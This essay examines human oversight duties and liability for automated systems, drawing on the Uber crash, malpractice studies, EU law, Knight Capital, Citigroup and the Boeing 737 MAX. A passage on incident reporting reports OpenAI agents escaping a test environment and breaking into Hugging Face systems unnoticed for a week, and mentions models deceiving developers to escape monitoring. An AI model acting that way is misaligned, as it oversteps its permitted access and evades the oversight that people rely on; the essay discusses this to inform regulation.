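The best recent example of a legal crumple zone is a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, which settled with the family. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide (Htin, *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*), and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She had been looking at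 her phone, and US investigators thought an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. She was partly to blame, but Uber had assigned her alone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and had supervised her poorly.

### Doctors, jurors and software makers

American malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done, whether or not they use software. A doctor who harms a patient by following a program's unusual advice cannot simply blame the program, while a doctor who rejects the advice and gives standard treatment should be fairly safe from liability. This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. Crootof and colleagues report a warning that this incentive could eventually reverse. If software becomes good enough, following it may become the standard of care, and a doctor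 who overrules it will take the legal risk.

Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. The results suggest that jurors judge a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard care. But when the AI recommended unusual treatment, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection, although the legal test should have favoured that doctor.

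In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment with about 1,300 people in the journal *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the bleed, 50 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, compared with 73 per cent when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 64 and 79 per cent. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, so the AI's answer alone changed participants' judgments. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms reduced this effect, at least for the bleed.

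These were short written cases, without the expert witnesses and deliberation of a trial, but they still show that an AI tool can make a doctor's legal position worse. A cautious radiologist might respond by accepting alerts that are probably wrong and ordering unnecessary scans. Judges may have a different bias. In a study described in Reason, 933 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human-driven one. But that study did not involve a doctor using a machine's output, so it does not show whether judges would excuse a doctor who relied on AI.

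Patients can also sue the manufacturer, but US law often protects drug and device makers that have adequately warned the doctor. The warning in Bendix's manual has a similar effect.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by defective software will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. Htin writes that a court must presume an AI system caused the harm if the system's complexity makes the causal link too difficult to explain. But the patient must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

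Another provision addresses the critics' objection more directly, because under it a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a program misses a tumour because of a defect and a tired doctor also fails to notice it, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the doctor or hospital. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss, so it will not help a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejected or an investor who lost money because of a faulty algorithm.

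### Trading firms and their managers

Financial regulators mostly punish the firm. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million over its faulty 2012 software release, in the first case under the market access rule. In 2024 two UK regulators fined Citigroup's London broker a total of £61.6 million over the mistaken order of May 2022. In both cases an employee made the immediate mistake, but the regulators focused on the controls that should have caught it.

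Fining the firm avoids the moral crumple zone, but shareholders pay the fine, and the managers who neglected the controls may lose very little. The annual certificate that US brokers' chief executives must sign is meant to prevent this. But Knight's 2012 certificate described the firm's processes without stating that its controls complied with the rule. The SEC treated this as a further breach by the firm and did not charge the chief executive.

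Britain goes further with its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Firms must also check every year that staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

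No prominent penalty under the regime has yet involved a trading algorithm, but a banking case shows how it can work. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of the regulators also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank properly checked whether its supplier was ready. He had months to ask, had access to the supplier, and was senior enough to call for a delay. The regulators did not fine the engineers working on the night of the move, who had none of these advantages.

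### When personal responsibility works

Defenders of oversight duties reply that people take more care when they may have to answer for the result. A captain who could lose a licence has a strong reason to read the checklist, and a manager who signs for a system is more likely to ask how it was tested. Victims also need someone to hold to account. McDermid, Morgan and Porter describe a *responsibility gap*, in which the normal conditions for holding anyone morally responsible for a harm are missing, and a similar gap in legal liability. If nobody answers for a machine's mistakes, the victims bear the loss themselves.

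The argument about victims supports making someone liable, but not necessarily the operator. A hospital or manufacturer can usually pay more than a nurse can, and the Product Liability Directive lets an injured patient claim compensation without proving that any individual was at fault.

The argument about care depends on what care would cost. American courts sometimes use a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

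B < P × L

Suppose an error in a diagnostic program harms one patient in 10,000, and each case costs €1 million. The expected loss is €100 per patient. A doctor who skips a €10 check that would catch the error is negligent, but a doctor who could catch it only by repeating the whole analysis for €500 is not. If the developer could remove the error for €200,000 and the program will serve a million patients, the repair costs 20 cents per patient, so the developer should clearly be the one to act.

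Htin points out that the doctor's burden may be practically infinite when the program detects patterns that no human can see. He would therefore require deployers to design the work around human abilities and train staff for failures, and developers to show that their systems are robust. Both would have to monitor the system and report its failures.

Personal responsibility works best for people who have the information to recognise a problem, the time to deal with it and the authority to change the outcome. A captain who decides before departure not to fly with a faulty instrument has all three, as does a risk manager who approves a trading limit. The captain of Qantas Flight 72 had the authority, but the controls did not respond to him, and fear of punishment would not have changed that.

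Punishment can make another accident more likely, because people who fear it hide their mistakes. For this reason, the US offers pilots limited protection from penalties if they promptly report a violation to a confidential system run by NASA. The protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations.

It is not always easy to tell who had control. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, compare a person who can only stop a system with one who works with it repeatedly to reach an answer. The second person has much more influence, but after many exchanges it is harder to say whether the person or the machine caused a mistake. A law that requires one clearly responsible individual may therefore encourage firms to give that person only an approve-or-stop button, which makes blame easy to assign but leaves the person little influence.

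Investigators can avoid some of this misplaced blame by starting with the people who set the working conditions. If an agency tells a clerk to review 300 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, the clerk has about a minute and a half for each. The threat of discipline might persuade the manager to lower the quota, but it will not give the clerk more time.

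## The objection that these rules will not fit general-purpose AI

Even a well-chosen overseer depends on other people's work. In aviation, medicine and algorithmic trading, somebody has tested the system for a known job and trained the person in charge, and somebody outside the company often investigates serious failures. General-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, often reaches its users without most of these safeguards. Lawmakers who copy only the oversight duty may therefore not get the results it had in the older fields.

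Two safety engineers make the strongest case for this objection. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can properly assess a model's risk unless its use is defined. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Neither paper is mainly about oversight duties, but the argument applies to them because an overseer cannot recognise a fault without knowing what the machine is supposed to do.

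### No defined task

Aviation certification covers one aircraft design, and the FDA authorised IDx-DR for one eye disease. Developers of self-driving cars set an *operational design domain*, meaning the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on a snowy city street.

Khlaaf points out that no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for all purposes, and sees no reason to start doing so for AI models. A model with countless uses has countless risks, so a general assessment of it has no clear stopping point. Ordinary software can have many uses too, but engineers can often work out from its design what it will do. This is harder with a machine-learning model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

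Dobbe argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine. Pilots can safely use imperfect weather forecasts because they get fresh measurements in flight and are trained for sudden changes. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. On this view, testing a model by itself could not show that it is safe.

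The main rules for general-purpose models in late 2026 do not tie them to a particular task. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whatever their customers use them for. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, and notes that the boundary moves with a model's tools, permissions and surroundings. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a company's servers, and a certificate for the model would not distinguish the two uses.

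### Untrained operators and unfamiliar failures

An airline captain needs a type rating for each model of large aircraft they fly, but anyone with an account can start an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. The AI Act requires competent overseers only for high-risk systems, which leaves out most everyday uses. Dobbe thinks it is unrealistic to expect lay users to spot malfunctions, and would make developers and deployers responsible for the ones they can foresee. A licence for AI operators would also be hard to design, because developers replace their models every few months and passing an exam on one model might be little evidence that someone could oversee the next.

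Even a trained operator needs to know what can go wrong. Mechanical and electronic parts fail at rates that engineers can measure. Conventional software fails because of design mistakes, so engineers build critical software by increasingly strict methods. Khlaaf argues that neither approach works well for AI models. Nobody can yet reliably quantify a model's failures, and many of the methods that give engineers confidence in conventional software have no equivalent for machine learning.

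*Assured autonomy* (2025) adds that training a model to imitate patterns does not make it respect hard limits or handle rare situations, where the worst losses occur. It quotes the researcher Cummings, who considers generative AI "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems".

General-purpose AI makes rehearsal difficult. Pilots can practise for an engine fire because engine fires are much alike. A company can practise cutting off an AI agent's access, but its staff may not know which behaviour should prompt them to do it, and automatic monitors do not reliably detect that behaviour. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

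### Reporting and investigation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention requires an independent investigation after an air crash. The investigation's sole objective is to prevent future accidents, as *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety* explains, and investigators may not apportion blame or liability. A UK order has the same rule under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*. The system also covers cases in which nobody died, such as Qantas Flight 72, after which Australian investigators published a detailed account of the flaw in Airbus's software.

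Medical device manufacturers must report serious incidents involving their products, a duty known as vigilance. Aviation also collects reports of events that caused no harm, for example through NASA's confidential system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse event reporting a critical first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation.

Legislators have begun to copy these duties into AI law. For high-risk systems, the AI Act allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The EU's medical device rules set the same three deadlines. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California gives frontier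 developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident.

These duties mostly begin only after harm has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues show that California's law covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside tests meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. No widely used system collects reports of near misses in AI. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

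In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A stop button was of little use during that week because nobody knew the agents needed to be stopped.

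OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to European regulators. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the AI Act made the incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

The outside investigation took place because OpenAI invited it, whereas an air accident investigator does not need the manufacturer's invitation. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove non-public information from the published text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It stands by its conclusions, but admits that in some drafting and editing decisions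 it took account of the risk that developers might not invite outsiders next time.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools. These records would help investigators in roughly the same way as an aircraft's flight recorders.

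### Staged release and access to evidence

Drug companies usually test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on perhaps a few hundred patients, and then in a larger trial before the FDA decides whether they may sell it. Trading firms launch an algorithm under cautious limits. AI developers also test their models and sometimes give them to a small group of customers first, but they largely choose the stages themselves. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), a June 2026 US executive order made federal assessment of frontier models voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing before release. A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

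Staged release has two further weaknesses for general-purpose AI. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), it cannot recall them, because people can keep their copies. A check before public release also does not cover internal tests, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during one.

Regulators have gained some access to evidence. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office received its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

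Other outside access depends on the developer's consent. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave assessors access to their most capable internal models, but any of the four could decline next time.

### Institutions that came after disasters

Supporters of applying these rules to AI can answer that aviation and medicine once lacked these conditions too. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. NASA started its confidential reporting system in 1976, partly in response.

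The FDA's powers grew in the same way. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 1916 the agency's predecessor tested a "snake oil" liniment, found that it was mostly mineral oil, and fined the seller $20. US law began requiring evidence that a drug was safe before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, and evidence that it worked in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

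So the lack of an institution may be a reason to create one. Law on AI incident reporting is already growing quickly. In July 2025 only China and the EU had compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws that address incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

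A developer that follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how this division of responsibilities reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries. The division resembles the separation between traders and risk staff in a trading firm.

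The FDA, however, took more than half a century to acquire its main powers over drugs, and a lawmaker who adopts an oversight duty now cannot count on institutions that may not exist for decades.

### Narrow uses of a general model

The reply is stronger where the use is narrow. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model only to draft discharge letters for adult patients, and a doctor must sign each one. The hospital can check whether the letters are accurate without assessing the model's ability to write poetry or computer code. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, so she objects to certifying a model for everything, not to regulating how people use it.

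Some tasks are hard to define by hand. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a mathematical method for deriving a system's operating limits from data, as a possible basis for certification. Dobbe is more cautious and suggests that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler, purpose-built models.

The July incident supports some of that caution. OpenAI's agents did not stay within the purpose of their test. The hospital therefore needs technical restrictions as well as written instructions. If the model should only draft letters, it should have no means of sending them or changing a patient's record.

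Trading rules already require automatic limits and retesting for algorithms that change often. This weakens another part of the objection, that AI changes too often to regulate. A company could set similar limits on an AI agent, such as blocking it from spending more than €500 or sending more than 20 messages an hour.

Every trading order has a price and a quantity, so a few numerical limits can catch many dangerous orders. No such limit will show whether an email is defamatory or a piece of code contains a security hole. Numerical limits therefore suit the AI agent actions that a company can count, but a reviewer or another program has to check the content of what the agent produces.

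### What an AI regulator could copy

Proposals for an AI regulator often take the FDA as a starting point. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines how FDA-style oversight might work for foundation models, the general models that other companies build products on. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) grew out of a wider call for AI to be scrutinized before it is sold.

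Such scrutiny is attractive partly because it produces knowledge. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell its product, and doctors and researchers learn from the results. The AI Now report treats this as a central lesson of the FDA, in a passage quoted in Remmelt (2024), *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. It argues that AI urgently needs regulation designed to produce information as well as safe products, because so little is known about how companies develop and deploy it.

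Critics may still doubt that a regulator could approve a general-purpose model as it approves a drug. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, and if a licensed doctor prescribes it for another, the doctor decides whether the evidence is good enough for that patient. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and people often use it without a professional making that judgment. Approval makes more sense for a particular product, such as the hospital's letter-writing tool, than for the model it runs on.

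Aviation's reporting and investigation rules look easier to copy, because an investigator can ask what went wrong without first defining everything the system might do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve the AI Act's reporting rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is a small step in the same direction, but it is weaker than the protection from penalties that US pilots can get for reporting a mistake.

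Lawmakers do not need to copy either model in full. *Beyond Training* also cites Vermeer's study of the rules for nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that each offers partial lessons for AI but none is a complete template.

### What would settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement turns on whether a deployer can define a task tightly enough to test human oversight of it. The hospital could try this by planting errors, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy, in some of the draft letters and counting how many the doctors catch. If they catch all of *n* planted errors, and the cases are independent and representative, the hospital can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of missed errors is below 3/*n*. With 300 errors, that is 1 per cent. If doctors really missed one error in 100, they would catch 300 in a row only about 5 per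 cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The calculation holds only if the planted errors resemble the ones the model makes and the doctors are as busy as usual. Defining the task matters because it lets the hospital draw a fair sample of letters and errors. If a model might do anything, nobody knows what to sample from, and a larger test doesn't solve that problem.

The hospital could then check a sample of signed letters from ordinary work. The definition is probably good enough if doctors miss about as many errors in these letters as in the test. It is too loose if the missed errors keep coming from cases nobody planned for, such as patients who moved between hospitals during treatment. The hospital would also have to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, and frequent changes could make the testing cost more than the tool saves.

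Success with discharge letters would support the reply for similar uses, but not for an agent told to "deal with my inbox". It might receive an invoice, a legal threat and a fraudster's message in the same morning. Before testing a person's oversight of the agent, the deployer would have to specify which of these it may handle, what it may do about each, and when it must stop and ask.

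## Can a person notice a fault and act in time?

A hospital can plant errors in draft letters and count how many its doctors catch. In aviation and trading, some of the best evidence comes from real faults, because investigators have reconstructed what the machine did and how people responded, sometimes second by second.

Someone who watches a machine can prevent harm only by noticing a fault, understanding it and acting on it before it does serious damage:

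*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(act) < *t*(damage)

Designers can often calculate how quickly a fault develops, such as how far a control surface moves in ten seconds, but they tend to assume how long people will take to notice it and act. Those assumptions failed badly for the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, for Knight Capital in 2012 and for Citigroup in 2022.

### What Boeing expected of pilots

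The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the nose up further. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked only when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

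Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop it for the rest of the flight, pilots had to flip two cutout switches. This also disabled the electric trim switches on the control wheel, so they had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, a year before certification, and increased its maximum stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Boeing had designed a safer version for a US Air Force tanker, which used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser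 only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the controls. Most pilots pull back instinctively when the nose drops, and on the tanker that was enough to switch the system off.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel or the heavier controls, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes the cutout switches. This expectation was supported by FAA guidance that manufacturers should assume pilots would act immediately, so that heavy control forces would not last for any significant time.

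Boeing's optimistic view of pilots helped to keep the failure's hazard rating low enough that the company did not have to build in a backup, such as a second sensor. That backup would have made the pilots' job easier.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. But the NTSB found that the tests did not include the sensor failure that could cause this movement. A false sensor reading would also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and bring up warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots had only the stabiliser movement to deal with. Boeing also had some evidence that delay could be disastrous. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a ten-second MCAS test scenario that one of the company's test pilots considered catastrophic.

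### Three crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, describes what happened next.

On the aircraft's next flight, Lion Air 043 to Jakarta, the stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued until landing. The captain kept the normal climb angle and take-off power, gave the controls to the first officer, compared the instruments, and concluded that his own were wrong. KNKT thinks he may have known about the aircraft's earlier instrument problems and its new sensor.

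After the crew began to retract the flaps, the aircraft failed to climb properly three times. A third pilot, in the spare cockpit seat, warned that it was diving, and the first officer said the controls were too heavy to hold back. The captain flipped the cutout switches and regained control. When he later switched the power back on, the nose dropped again, and he cut the power for the rest of the flight.

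According to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019), the third pilot's help seems to have been crucial. He could watch the whole cockpit while the other two flew and worked through checklists.

The crew then flew on to Jakarta instead of turning back. The newspaper wrote that procedures required them to land as soon as possible. KNKT found no such instruction in the three checklists the crew had used, but still called the decision highly unusual.

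After landing, the captain reported the warnings on his displays but not the stick shaker, which he thought was a result of the airspeed problem, or his use of the cutout switches. The crew also put the switches back to normal. The engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the airspeed and altitude systems and did not find the bad sensor. A warning that the two angle sensors disagreed would probably have led engineers to it, but a software error had disabled that warning on aircraft without an optional display. The next crew took off with the same fault and no account of how Flight 043's crew had saved the aircraft.

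That crew flew Lion Air 610 the following morning. These are the main events, in local time:

- 06:20:35: The captain's stick shaker starts as the nose lifts off the runway.
- 06:21:37: The captain asks the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. He gets no response.
- 06:22:33: The flaps finish retracting, and the stabiliser pushes the nose down for about ten seconds.
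- 06:22:41: The captain asks for the flaps to come out again. This disables MCAS, but neither pilot has any training or manual that would tell him so.
- 06:25:17: The first officer finds the airspeed checklist and starts to read it.
- 06:25:27: The flaps are fully retracted again, and MCAS resumes.
- 06:26:32: While the first officer is still reading, the controller gives the first of four heading instructions in about a minute.
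- 06:28:18: The captain sends a flight attendant to fetch an engineer who is travelling as a passenger.

The automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The captain kept correcting it with the trim switches, and each correction worked for a few seconds, which may have made the fault look less like the continuous runaway that Boeing expected pilots to recognise. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The force on the control column reached 103 pounds, and the aircraft kept descending until it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

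The first officer took three minutes and 40 seconds to begin the checklist after the captain first asked for it. The checklist probably would not have helped, because one step required a stable aircraft and MCAS kept destabilizing it. The first officer's training records showed earlier trouble with checklists and aircraft handling. A stronger first officer might have done better, but Boeing had assumed in its assessment that handling the failure would not require exceptional skill.

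The third crew knew more because the FAA had ordered airlines on 7 November 2018 to update the flight manual with the effects of a false sensor reading. Under the order, pilots had to flip the cutout switches and leave them that way for the rest of the flight.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain began to correct the movement about three seconds after it ended, but did not fully reverse it. After MCAS pushed the nose down again, the crew discussed the cutout switches and used them.

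The aircraft was still badly out of trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. They had cut power to the electric trim, which could have relieved the force, and the hand-turned wheel is hard to move at high speed. The recorder showed two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had switched the power back on. MCAS activated five seconds later, and all 157 people on board died.

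None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between the assumptions used for certification and the experience of pilots facing several alarms at once. He added that the agency had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still lost control, which suggests that a better manual would not have been enough.

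### What changed after the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. Three concerned existing designs: the FAA should have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alarms that might accompany a failure, have other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft, and alert foreign regulators. Two more asked the FAA to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into its certification rules. The last two called for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action when many alarms go off.

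The need for better methods was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no available way to estimate how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design. The certification guidance that Boeing followed dated from 1988.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after requiring changes that made MCAS more like the tanker version. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train for MCAS failures in a simulator. The redesign reduces what pilots must do in the first few seconds, so it should help even a crew that is slow to find the cause.

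For other aircraft, Congress passed a law in December 2020 requiring the FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when they assess significant changes to an existing design. The standard is sensible, but it depends on how manufacturers find out which response times are realistic.

### Knight Capital's missed warnings

Knight's staff had more warning than the pilots. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program that the broker had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The program split large orders into small ones, and a counter stopped it once the original order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest the old program.

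In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the signal for starting the old program. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the old program and reported an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Staff therefore had 89 minutes to find the fault before it could do its worst damage, but no reason to think they should look for one.

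When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders without counting how many it had filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million executions, or completed trades:

4,000,000 ÷ (45 × 60) ≈ 1,480 per second

EU rules now require alerts to arrive within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in that time, and almost 89,000 more if a person had then taken a minute to read the alert and stop the system.

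Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened. Their main monitoring screen showed the position but not the limit, so they had to remember the limit. The screen produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in some shares and net sales of about $3.15 billion in others. The limit counted both, so the relevant total was $6.65 billion:

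$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.46 million per second

At that average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in about 0.8 seconds. The real rate probably varied and may have been lower at first, when only one server was faulty. Even at a tenth of the average, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted after about eight seconds.

Knight's technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The old program then started on those servers too. Removing a recent change is often a reasonable first step, but they did it before disconnecting the system from the market. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect it.

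Knight lost $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. At that rate, it is expensive to diagnose a problem before stopping it.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup had limits that worked and two teams to watch for trouble. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the two UK regulators that supervised the firm, describe how a mistaken order still reached the market. (The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority.)

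On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool that could have helped build the basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly, but typed 58 million in the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the value before continuing, but in a field that depended on a price feed that was also unavailable. The software had used a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

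At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard blocks and the rest were for soft blocks. The most useful soft warning would have given the value of the whole basket, but it was at the bottom of the list and listed the value as unavailable because of missing market data.

At two seconds a line, reading the whole list would have taken almost 24 minutes. The trader instead dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. A final window then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This warning was short and clear, so poor design does not explain the whole mistake. A trader who has just dismissed hundreds of warnings may be less likely to read one more.

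The regulators' documents give two figures for the amount that Citigroup's controls blocked, $248 billion and $255 billion. They count different stages:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
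| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |

The lower figure covers only the hard blocks on entry. Adding the seven orders that the trading system rejected gives $255 billion. There were more hard-block warnings than blocked orders, perhaps because one order could exceed the limits on both value and number of shares.

The hard blocks applied to each order in the basket separately. Citigroup's New York desk also had a hard block on any basket worth more than $4 billion, but the London desk did not. Such a block would have stopped the whole basket at 08:56 without anyone having to read a warning.

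The trading system began selling at 08:56:40. Within six seconds it produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk, which usually monitored clients' orders, did not pass on the alerts. When share prices fell, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation, although the evidence was on their own monitoring system.

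A separate risk team also missed most of the alerts about suspended orders, because its software filtered out 226 of the 234 that the trading system had produced. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, got no reply and tried again four hours later.

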